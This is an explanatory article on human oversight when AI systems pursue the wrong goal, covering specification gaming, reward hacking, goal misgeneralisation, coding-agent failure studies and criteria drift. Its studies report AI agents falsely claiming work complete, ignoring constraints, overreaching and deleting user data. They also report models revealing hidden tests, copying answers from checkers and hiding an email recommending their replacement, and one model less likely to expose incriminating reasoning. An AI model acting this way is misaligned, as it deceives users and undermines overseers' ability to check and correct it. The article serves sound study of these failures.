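# Human oversight of AI systems that pursue the wrong version of a goal

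## What does it mean for an AI system to pursue the wrong version of a goal?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the work people do to make sure that an AI system delivers what they wanted. It is needed because people who delegate a task to an AI system express only part of the result they have in mind, in words or as a score, and the output depends on the system's training and instructions. Sometimes that output meets every stated requirement and is still useless to the person who asked for it. Several different failures can cause this, and they require different remedies.

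An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as editing files or running commands, over many steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda, adds in its glossary that agents work "with little to no human oversight". People often run agents this way, but the technology doesn't require it. The *supervisor* is the person who is responsible for the delegated work and can correct, reject or stop it. *Oversight* is the supervisor's work of specifying the task, watching the system, checking what it produces and correcting it.

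### The goal, the specification and the system

When a person delegates work to an AI system, the intended goal, the specification and what the system optimises can differ. The *intended goal* is what the person wants, including what they have not said. The *specification* is whatever states that goal for the system, such as a prompt, rule, plan, test, rubric or reward (a numerical score that steers training). What the system optimises is the outcome its behaviour tends to bring about.

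*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers, makes nearly the same distinctions with the terms ideal, design and revealed specification. Its example is a robot that moves a mug. The designer wants the mug in its new place, reasonably soon, with nothing broken, and this is the ideal specification. The design specification is the formula the designer writes, which encourages distance from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is the robot's observed behaviour when given that formula. What a system optimises is harder to determine than how it behaves, because an observer has to infer it and the same behaviour may fit several goals.

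The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term goal misspecification when the fault is in the specification, which doesn't match the intended goal. A system that follows a bad specification perfectly will deliver bad work, and a more capable system may deliver more of it. The report uses the term goal misgeneralisation when the fault is in the system, which optimises something other than what was specified. This can happen even when the specification is right. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both problems can occur at once.

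Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of its support desk. The managers want customers' problems solved, but solved problems are hard to measure, so they count closed tickets. The count is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in that an agent can satisfy without achieving the goal. Under plan A, the agent closes 90 tickets and solves 80 problems. Under plan B, it closes 100 tickets but solves only 50 problems, because it closes many of them after sending a stock reply. Plan B scores higher by ten tickets, but the managers would prefer plan A if they knew it solved thirty more problems. The fault lies in the specification, because an agent that chooses plan B is doing what the specification rewards.

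Now suppose the managers had specified the reward correctly, so that the agent earned it only for problems that customers later confirmed as solved. If nearly all the tickets in training were password resets, closing a ticket would usually have meant solving the problem. The agent could have learned to close tickets quickly and kept doing so with harder complaints, even though this earns no reward there. Customers would be no better off than under plan B, but a better-worded reward would not have helped.

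### Wiener, Goodhart and the boat race

The worry goes back at least to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) told users of machines to make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His warning applies when people cannot usefully interfere once the machine has started, because it acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to get the information in time. In one of his examples, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum productivity, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable stock before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In another, a machine learns to fight wars from a war game and wins on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

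Wiener also compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, an off-switch does not help the operator much if he does not know when to use it.

Goodhart's law is a related idea about measurement. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) words it, a proxy metric ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target for optimisation. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, traces the law to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart on British monetary management. The law also applies to human institutions. Skalse and colleagues cite universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings. Rudner and Toner describe a company that wants its staff to understand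 a topic and requires them to attend a yearly training session, which the employees sit through but mostly ignore.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes the best-known case of a machine pursuing the wrong version of a goal. An agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by trial and error on a reward. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.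 Anyone watching the screen could see that something was wrong, but someone who checked only the score would have missed it.

### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse and colleagues turned this intuition into a definition. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. J(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average, with later rewards counting for less if the designer so chooses. Let J₁ be the value of a policy according to the proxy reward and J₂ its value according to the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of available policies, if that set contains policies π and π′ such that

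J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. At the support desk, switching from policy A to policy B raises the proxy reward from 90 to 100 and lowers the true reward from 80 to 50. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable.

An incomplete specification is not always hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values the three rooms equally. If the reward covers only the attic and the bedroom, a plan that scores higher never leaves the owner worse off. If it covers only the attic, the reward is hackable, because the robot scores more by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Small changes in what the owner wants can also make a specification hackable. If the rooms are worth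 1, 1.5 and 2, an instruction that treats them as equal is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same instruction is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above cleaning only the kitchen.

The robot has only eight plans, one for each combination of rooms. Most agents have far more freedom, and for them the main theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies that almost no proxy is safe. The theorem applies when the available policies include an *open set*, roughly a region within which the agent can shift its action probabilities a little in any direction. In that case, unless one of the two rewards is constant and so ranks nothing, an unhackable proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, so a simplified score that leaves out part of that ranking can mislead.

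The reason is geometric. A policy's value is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s,a) · F(s,a),

where R(s,a) is the reward for action a in situation s, and F(s,a) is how often the policy takes that action there, with the same discount for later steps. Treat each policy as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies. Each reward then forms an even slope across the space. Two slopes that do not point the same way leave some direction that runs uphill on one and downhill on the other, and an agent with enough freedom can move in it.

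The theorem assumes that there are finitely many situations and actions, and that the reward depends only on the current situation and action. It holds however training searches among policies. It also holds if we consider only policies that score close to the best, or only those that act almost without randomness, because both sets still contain open regions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later derived the theorem differently, as a special case of a more general result.

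Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite list of policies always allows some unhackable proxy that neither scores every policy the same nor merely repeats the true ranking, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found that their proof needs one more condition, that the frequencies of the listed policies do not all lie on a single line. In the support desk example, if only A and B are on the list, a score can only rank them correctly, tie them or reverse them, so no such proxy exists. If the list also includes a plan C that solves 60 problems and is not just a blend of A and B, a score can put A first and tie B with C without ranking a worse plan above a better one. This score is a simplification of the true ranking because it only drops the distinction between B and C. Skalse and colleagues show that simplifications of this kind need further conditions, and that some true rewards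 have no simplification even on a finite list.

The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues concede. One reversed pair anywhere among the available policies makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the agent is to find it. A system with a hackable proxy won't necessarily hack it, and field evidence is needed to show how often systems in use do. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues later proposed a less strict test, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. Under this test, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and it counts as hacking only if the policy that is best for the proxy gets less true reward than the reference did. If no plan closes more tickets than B, then B is hacking if the support team had been solving 70 problems before the agent arrived, but an improvement if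 the team had been solving 40, though a smaller improvement than A.

### Telling one failure from another

*Specification gaming* means satisfying the specification in a way that defeats the intended goal. When the specification is a training reward, researchers call it reward hacking. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) attribute it to the way people specify the task, not to any flaw in the learning algorithm. They describe a robot arm whose designers wanted a red Lego block on top of a blue one and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues add that such tricks lie on a spectrum with welcome inventions, such as the Go program AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, and that no objective test separates the two. Surprise at a solution is therefore poor evidence of gaming.

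An AI system that pursues the wrong goal behaves differently from one that is simply incompetent. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) examined an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent, which would usually leave its total reward near zero. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided every obstacle and kept following until its total reward was well below zero, even though it could observe the losses.

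That second result is *goal misgeneralisation*. Shah and colleagues define it as a case where a system keeps the abilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour in a new situation fits a different goal that matched the intended one during training. The definition does not require the system to have desires or store a goal internally. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a simpler case from the platform game CoinRun, which rewards the player only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent often missed it and ran on to the end. Placing the coin at random in more of the training levels made this failure rarer. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has since tested agents from more than 100 training pipelines, each in more than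 250 unfamiliar environments, to see how well training predicts behaviour.

An honest misreading happens when a request has two meanings and the system, in good faith, acts on the wrong one. A clarifying sentence should correct it.

| Failure | At the support desk | What the output shows |
|---|---|---|
| Specification gaming | The managers reward closed tickets, and the agent closes them unsolved | Competent work that meets the specification and misses the goal |
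| Incompetence | The agent attempts to solve problems and sends muddled replies | Work that serves no evident goal |
| Honest misreading | The managers say "clear the old tickets", meaning answer them, and the agent deletes them | Competent work on a different task |
| Goal misgeneralisation | After training on password resets, the agent closes harder tickets just as fast | Good work on familiar tickets, competent but wrong work on new ones |

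A supervisor can often recognise incompetence from the output alone, provided they can judge the work at all. The other three are much harder to tell apart, because each produces competent work that serves some other end. Comparing the output with the specification helps: if the work meets the specification but not the managers' needs, the specification was at fault. This comparison is less useful for telling a misreading from a misgeneralised goal. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an older language model, ten worked examples of sums with exactly two unknown letters, in which the computer first asks for the missing values. Given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher replied "What's 6?" A person who saw only that reply might suppose that the instruction was unclear. But the prompt included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known, and Gopher handled sums with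 one or three unknowns correctly. Only the whole series of sums revealed that Gopher tended to ask at least one question before answering.

When the intended goal and the wrong one lead to the same behaviour, the output doesn't show which one a system is pursuing. In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that runs to the end of the level both finish at the coin. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar general result about honesty. An agent that reports its own beliefs and an agent that predicts what its evaluators will accept give the same answers as long as the evaluators are right. Therefore, no training method that relies on feedback and looks only at behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. The theorem is about training and rules out only a guarantee, but a person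 reviewing finished work faces the same difficulty, because good results from situations where two goals coincide are consistent with both, however many results there are.

To tell them apart, a supervisor needs a *discriminating test*, a check whose result depends on whether the system pursued the intended goal or the proxy. Moving the coin was one such test. At the support desk, a manager could call 50 customers whose tickets the agent had closed. If every solved problem is among the closed tickets, about 44 of the 50 customers should say their problem was solved under plan A, and about 25 under plan B.

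## Is the request at fault, or the system?

When an AI agent delivers the wrong thing, the user can reword the request and try again. That works if the request left something out, but much less well if the agent did not follow a clear instruction. The best evidence on how often each happens comes from programming, because many developers have published full records of their conversations with agents. Experiments add to this evidence by changing either the model or the request while keeping the other the same.

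### What developers object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with a coding agent. The sessions came from 1,639 repositories, the project folders that hold a program's code and its history. Of the sessions, 14,789 were chat histories from September 2024 to April 2026 that developers had published with a tool called SpecStory. The other 5,785 came from developers who agreed to public logging through another tool, Entire.io, in early 2026. Some developers used the agent in a code editor, and others in a terminal, a text window for typing commands.

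The researchers counted a failure only if the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. A language model, GPT-5.4, read whole sessions, because a complaint in the eighth message may only make sense in light of an instruction in the third. It picked out 29,896 possible episodes, each with supporting quotations. The researchers inspected 100 of these and found two recurring kinds of false alarm. The model had flagged behaviour that the developer never complained about, or had attributed to the agent things the log could not show, such as work done outside the chat. The same model then filtered the episodes to remove these errors and kept 16,118, or 54 percent. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93 percent genuine.

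GPT-5.4 also labelled each episode's form and cause, using categories that two researchers developed by reading samples. An episode can have more than one form, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent.

| Form of failure | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit constraint | 38.33% | The agent keeps asking for confirmation after the developer tells it to stop |
| Misreading intent | 26.95% | The developer asks for pagination and gets a page that scrolls forever |
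| Inaccurate self-reporting | 22.58% | The agent declares a feature complete, and it fails when the developer uses it |
| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | The agent adds a test that expects the wrong answer |
| Wrong diagnosis of the project | 11.56% | The agent blames old settings for errors in the current code |
| Overreach | 10.20% | The developer asks why a slide is in landscape, and the agent changes its shape |
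| Malformed commands | 2.87% | The agent uses syntax that the developer's terminal doesn't accept |

GPT-5.4 attributed 73.68 percent of the cases where an agent broke an explicit constraint to the agent's failure to follow an instruction it had clearly received. These cases alone make up about 28 percent of all episodes. One developer asked for a minimal database change to allow a single column to be empty, and the agent turned it into a full migration workflow.

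Vague requests mattered more where the agent had misread the developer's intent. Underspecified instructions accounted for 44.10 percent of those cases, or about 12 percent of all episodes. In the pagination example, the developer asked only "could we paginate?", and endless scrolling is a plausible answer.

Across all the forms, the most common cause was a failure to follow a clear instruction (36.49 percent), while an underspecified instruction accounted for 15.36 percent. Agents also acted before they had looked at enough of the project (11.11 percent), went beyond the scope of the request (9.47 percent), lost track of earlier decisions (4.30 percent) or followed a default habit instead of what the developer had asked for (2.44 percent). The log did not show the cause in 26.85 percent of cases. That share was highest for faulty code and inaccurate self-reports, at nearly half.

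The cause labels are less reliable than the labels for form. When two researchers labelled the same 100 episodes, they agreed on the cause 65 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 matched their reconciled answer 72 percent of the time. One of the study's examples shows why the line is hard to draw. An agent helping to set up passwordless login changed the configuration in a way that destroyed existing user data, then proposed changes that would have deleted the user accounts again. Tang and colleagues list this as a failure to follow instructions, but they say the agent should have inferred the constraint once the data loss was visible. The first deletion may therefore have broken an unstated rule, though the developer had stated it at length by the second attempt.

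A more serious limitation is that the study includes only failures that developers objected to in writing, so it misses any that they quietly fixed or never noticed. Tang and colleagues point out that developers tend to complain when an agent breaks a constraint but often just repair a small coding error, so constraint violations are probably a smaller share of all failures than of recorded ones. False reports of success can also hide failures from the study. In one session, a developer asked the agent to confirm that a task was complete, and the agent replied that all ten items were in place. The developer learned this was false only when the feature produced a database error. If the developer had believed the report and moved on, the session would have looked like a success in the log.

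In 90.50 percent of the recorded failures, the developer only wasted effort and lost trust. Just 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. But the agents rarely fixed problems by themselves. A resolution appears in the logs for only 9.33 percent of episodes. In 91.49 percent of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer pushed back, and in 2.99 percent it corrected itself without prompting.

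Between February 2025 and April 2026, failures per developer message fell, but the shares that involved broken constraints or inaccurate self-reporting rose. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may favour correct code and completed tasks because these are easier to measure than honest reporting or obedience to a developer's constraints. Broken constraints were more common in terminal sessions (49.49 percent of episodes) than in code editors (32.26 percent), while vague instructions were less common in the terminal (11.15 against 17.65 percent). Developers tend to delegate larger tasks from the terminal, but the two groups also used different agents, so task size may not explain the difference.

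### Is every failure a gap in the request?

Another view attributes nearly all of these failures to the request. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026), a paper mainly about automated detection, describes reward hacking in deployed systems as a gap between stated and intended requirements. In its notation, I is the intended goal, which includes the options the user has already rejected and the reasons. The prompt, P, captures only part of I, so P serves as the proxy reward and I as the true reward.

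Belenky and colleagues apply four established variants of Goodhart's law to prompts:

- In the regressional variant, the proxy and the goal go together only under ordinary effort. "Make it fast" usually encourages good engineering, but an agent that pursues speed hard enough writes code that nobody can maintain.
- In the extremal variant, more of the proxy eventually makes things worse. An agent told to maximise test coverage may write tests that run every line of a program and check nothing.
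- In the causal variant, the proxy is only a symptom of the goal. Careful developers write tests, but adding tests to careless code doesn't make it correct.
- In the adversarial variant, the agent actively exploits the gap, for example by reading the program that checks its work and copying out the expected answers.

The account fits the pagination request well. It does not fit the broken constraints, because a developer who told the agent to stop asking for confirmation already put that requirement into P. The adversarial example is harder to classify. Few people would think to write "don't copy the answers from the checking program", so the requirement was unstated. But if every unstated prohibition counts as a fault in the request, the request is always at fault, and the distinction no longer helps anyone decide what to fix.

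A prompt is also only loosely comparable to a reward. Training adjusts a model towards its reward over many trials, whereas a prompt goes to a model whose habits training has already formed. One model may therefore exploit a gap in a request where another does what the user meant. In that case, rewording the request is only one possible remedy.

### The same request, a different model

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, built eight settings that give a model the chance to game its specification. Three involve coding or work at a command line:

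- In a data-entry job, one of the task files is empty, and the model knows that the checking program looks only for an answer in the right format. Gaming means inventing an answer without mentioning the missing task.
- In two sets of programming problems, one easy and one hard, one of the tests expects a wrong result. Gaming means submitting code that passes it anyway.

The other five do not involve code:

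- A sales agent that cannot reach its quota honestly can log invalid sales.
- A customer-service agent can withhold the link for rating its work from customers who are likely to rate it badly.
- An email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing it.
- In one multiple-choice test, the model learns that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer.
- In another, it chooses between a harmful action with a high reward and a harmless one with a low reward.

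Every leading model the researchers tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the ranking matters less here than the fact that models behaved differently when given identical requests.

To find out why, the researchers compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, the second model was a version of the first with extra training, which included reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, mostly mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check. The model with extra training gamed more often in all four pairs, with relative increases from 32 to 170 percent. (An increase of 170 percent would take a rate of 10 percent to 27 percent.) The average relative increase was 301 percent in the coding settings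 and 43 percent in the others. Both models in each pair received the same requests, so the wording cannot explain the rise. Some of the rise may reflect ability, because the models without this training struggled with the harder settings and sometimes failed before they had a chance to game.

Increasing reasoning effort had a weaker effect. All six models in this comparison gamed more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming.

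These staged tests do not show how often models game specifications in ordinary work. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed evidence on systems available up to mid-2025 and rated reward hacking only "weakly plausible". They found low base rates and no confirmation that it arises under natural conditions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, and they warn against reading it as a low probability. The coding sessions come from real use, but the study did not count specification gaming separately. An agent that ignores an instruction is not necessarily gaming a specification, because it may gain nothing by it on any measure.

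### When cheating counts as success

More recent evidence comes from a June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, called the model's time horizon. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the model attempted more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

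METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task rules out. In one task, the model revealed the hidden tests by concealing code in its intermediate submissions. In another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

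The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts. METR usually counts them as failures, which gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gives over 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, but with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement.

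Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves three properly, cheats on five and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the model succeeds on 30 percent of the tasks, so its time horizon is less than eight hours. If cheating counts as success, it succeeds on 80 percent, so its horizon is more than eight hours. A supervisor who checks only whether the tests passed is unknowingly counting cheating as success. Counting cheating as failure depends on catching it, so if METR missed any, its figure of 11.3 hours is too high.

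The wording of the tasks may be partly to blame, since METR believes that prompts and exact instructions can affect how often a model cheats. But newer results suggest that much also depends on the model. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time when it ran without production safeguards, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

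These figures come from OpenAI, which revised the card six days after publishing it to say that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The card also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. METR had warned in June that it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. The fall from 48 percent to zero is good news if the test still measures what it measured for Sol, which is hard to confirm from outside the company.

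### The same model, a clearer request

Clearer instructions reduce gaming, but by very different amounts. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues added a line to their prompts telling the model not to use the available loophole. Gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had started at a low rate. It dropped almost to zero in the sales setting but by much less in the programming problems. The researchers knew the loophole because they had built it, and they expect weaker results in real use, where nobody can list every exploit beforehand.

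They also tried giving models an honest alternative to gaming an impossible task. In the data-entry job, they told the model to skip anything it could not solve, and gaming fell to 7 percent for Grok and below 3 percent for every other model. An equivalent option in the programming problems worked less well. Across the settings with impossible tasks, the option greatly reduced gaming by models from OpenAI and xAI, but it made little difference to the others and sometimes slightly increased their gaming.

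Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had similar results. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking*, the model hacked impossible coding problems 37.5 percent of the time with no special prompt and 20.0 percent when the prompt told it not to. The instruction reduced the hacking rate by nearly half but did not eliminate it.

Sometimes rewording the request is enough to correct the behaviour. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic on a benchmark in which the model helped a customer by finding an indirect way around a rule against modifications. The model stopped doing this when Anthropic rewrote the policy to say that it was meant to prevent any route to a modification. The request was at fault here because the original rule covered only the direct route.

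Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested how much stating the goal helps. They used Boat Race, a small grid game in which the designers want the agent to complete laps but the agent earns points for stepping onto arrow tiles. With no stated goal, the model Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9.06 on the designers' hidden measure. When told in the prompt to complete laps, it scored 21.96. A related model trained to reason, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored 48.42 with no stated goal. Stating the goal to the first model closed a little over half of the gap between the two.

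Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the specification is not the main cause of the failure. Their comparison covers one game and two models, and the difference between the models may reflect ability more than gaming. Without a stated goal, the first model also scored −19.94 on the visible points, so it was failing at the proxy too. The result still shows that a capable model can sometimes work out an unstated goal. But completing laps in this game also earned more visible points than the first model scored, so the reasoning model did not have to choose between the goal and the score.

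### How much could better specification prevent?

According to the coding study's labels, a better request is the obvious remedy for about 15 percent of the failures that developers complained about. If vague requests also caused every episode whose cause was undetermined, the share would be at most 42 percent. The true share is probably lower, because many of those episodes involved broken code or false reports of success, and the developer had usually made it clear enough that the code should work.

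Explicit limits might prevent some further failures. A developer could write "explain this, but don't change anything" or "read the error log before you edit". Such instructions address two causes, going beyond the request and acting too soon, which account for up to 21 percent of episodes. But they only help if the agent obeys them, and in the largest group of failures, at 36 percent, agents did not follow clear instructions. Rewording the request does little to prevent those failures. Preventing them requires a different model, permissions that make the unwanted action impossible, or a supervisor who checks.

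These percentages cover only complaints about programming. Models also game specifications in the non-coding settings, which include sales and customer service, but those short simulated tasks can't be used to estimate comparable percentages for office work. Vague requests may also cause more harm than the complaints suggest, because a developer who never thought of a requirement is unlikely to notice when the agent's work doesn't meet it.

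## Do people know what they want before they see the work?

A supervisor can check work against an intended goal only if they have one. Often that goal is incomplete in the person's mind, not just in the request. People may be unable to describe part of what they want, and another part may not exist until they see a result.

### Four reasons why a goal is incomplete

Some standards are *tacit*, meaning people apply them without being able to put them into words. An editor can hear that a sentence is clumsy but struggle to write a rule that would catch it.

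Other gaps come from circumstances nobody foresaw. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, asked dietitians to write criteria for good weight-loss advice. One dietitian ruled out the paleo diet and carb cycling only after seeing a model recommend them.

A person's wants can also conflict. A pupil stuck on an equation wants to finish it and to learn how to solve it. A full solution gets the equation finished, but a hint does more to help the pupil learn. If the pupil asks for both, the system still has to decide how much of the solution to give.

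Some preferences form only when a person sees a result. Someone who wants a green kitchen may have no opinion about shades of green until the samples are on the wall.

These gaps call for different remedies. Good questions can draw out a tacit standard, and a wide range of examples can expose an unforeseen case. When preferences conflict, someone has to decide between them, and a longer description can't replace that decision. Asking questions beforehand won't reveal a preference that doesn't exist yet.

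### Grading changes the criteria

*Criteria drift* is the change in a person's standards as they judge outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues introduced the term in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after watching nine people grade a language model's outputs. The nine included software engineers, startup executives and consultants, and all had experience building products on such models.

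The model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, had been told to extract up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets, describe each entity in a sentence and not extract hashtags. The participants had up to 40 minutes to produce a set of automatic checks to separate good outputs from bad ones. A tool called EvalGen suggested criteria, which they could edit, then generated several possible checks for each criterion. Meanwhile, the participants marked outputs with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the tool kept the checks that best matched their marks.

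Five of the nine participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants had decided that the extracted entities must be proper nouns, and at first rejected any output that broke this rule. After seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

The rule about hashtags caused more trouble. Some outputs listed "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and one participant, who had to decide whether that was acceptable, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two others had the same criterion but meant different things by it. One wanted Nike left out altogether, while the other wanted it listed without the symbol. EvalGen gave both a check that searched for the symbol, and the results matched only the second person's grades.

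People need a standard to grade outputs, but they work out part of that standard by grading, which Shankar and colleagues describe as a catch-22. For example, the rule "Entities must be proper nouns" doesn't specify how to grade an output that contains two proper nouns and one ordinary word, and nobody has to decide until such an output turns up. The decision then becomes part of the standard and casts doubt on the person's earlier grades. One participant twice mentioned giving an output a bad grade only to be consistent with previous grades, so the grade may have reflected a standard that the participant no longer held.

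The study had only nine participants, each in one short session. Most worked on a task the researchers supplied, so they may have started with weaker views than people who delegate their own work. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because participants adapted them to the particular outputs they saw. They compare this to teachers revising a marking scheme as common errors appear. The argument is reasonable, but a study this small and short can't confirm it.

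A later study, *EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), found similar behaviour in 15 practitioners, who each refined criteria for an automated evaluator over six tasks. They made some criteria more specific and others more general, and sometimes changed their own judgements instead. The researchers recommend showing people varied tasks so that their criteria don't become too specific.

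### Do the outputs reveal the criteria or shape them?

Criteria drift has two possible explanations. Looking at outputs may help people discover what they already wanted, or it may give them new wants that depend on which outputs they happened to see. In the second case, the supervisor adopts standards from the system's own work and is no longer checking that work independently.

Szymanski and colleagues raise this objection after a study that collected people's criteria separately before and after they saw outputs. They recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay people who had used nutrition advice or tutoring. Each participant read a request to a language model and wrote criteria for a good response. Participants then read three responses, each from a different model, and revised or added to their list.

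Some changes look like discovery. Participants added criteria when a response left something out or got something wrong, as the dietitian did with the paleo diet. Other changes look more like imitation. After one response began by stating whether a breakfast cereal was a good choice, a dietitian wrote that a response should state this right away. The dietitians wrote no criteria about whether the text was easy to understand before seeing any responses, but an average of 4.2 each afterwards. They may always have cared about clarity and noticed it only when a response was unclear, or the responses may have drawn their attention from substance to presentation.

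Szymanski and colleagues compare the second possibility to overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. They leave the question open, and they couldn't settle it with their study design because everyone in a given field saw the same responses.

A better test would vary what people see. Suppose 40 dietitians write criteria for the same request, then half read responses laid out in bullet points and the other half read responses that include questions about the client's history. If the two groups then write different criteria, the responses had some influence, but they may only have reminded each group of different things it already cared about. The researchers should therefore show each group the other set as well. Both groups should then end up with much the same list if the responses only revealed what people already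 wanted. If each group still favours the features it saw first, the responses have shaped its criteria.

Criteria that reflect what a person really wants should also last. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes four signs of a genuine preference: it stays the same over time, survives a rewording of the question, predicts what the person chooses and fits their related attitudes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains models on people's judgements of the models' outputs, and some recorded judgements seem to fall short of this standard. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of prompts.

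In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) tested whether people rate the same idea consistently over time. They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate one human-written research idea and six AI-generated ones. Typically about three weeks later, the same people rated the human-written idea again, with another six AI-generated ideas. Their two overall scores for the human-written idea agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. An individual's score had to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 to be distinguishable from noise.

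The title of the study claims more than this result supports. The average score rose by 0.44 points, but the margin of error included zero, so much of the change in people's ratings may have been random. Zhang and colleagues also found no significant change in how much weight people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity. This suggests that their priorities were stable, but the researchers supplied the list of qualities, so participants couldn't add new ones. The study also had no comparison group that saw different ideas between the two ratings.

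In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty online annotators picked the better of two AI responses and then explained why. In four trials per annotator, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Annotators failed to report 91 percent of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. One annotator had chosen a response that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. After the swap, the annotator praised the other response, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

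People can evidently invent reasons for whatever is in front of them, and a person who writes criteria after looking at outputs may do the same. But the annotators were judging unfamiliar text they had no stake in, and they couldn't see the two responses side by side when they explained their choice. Some of their explanations also drew on the response they had actually chosen, so they remembered some of it. A manager who will have to use the work may be harder to fool.

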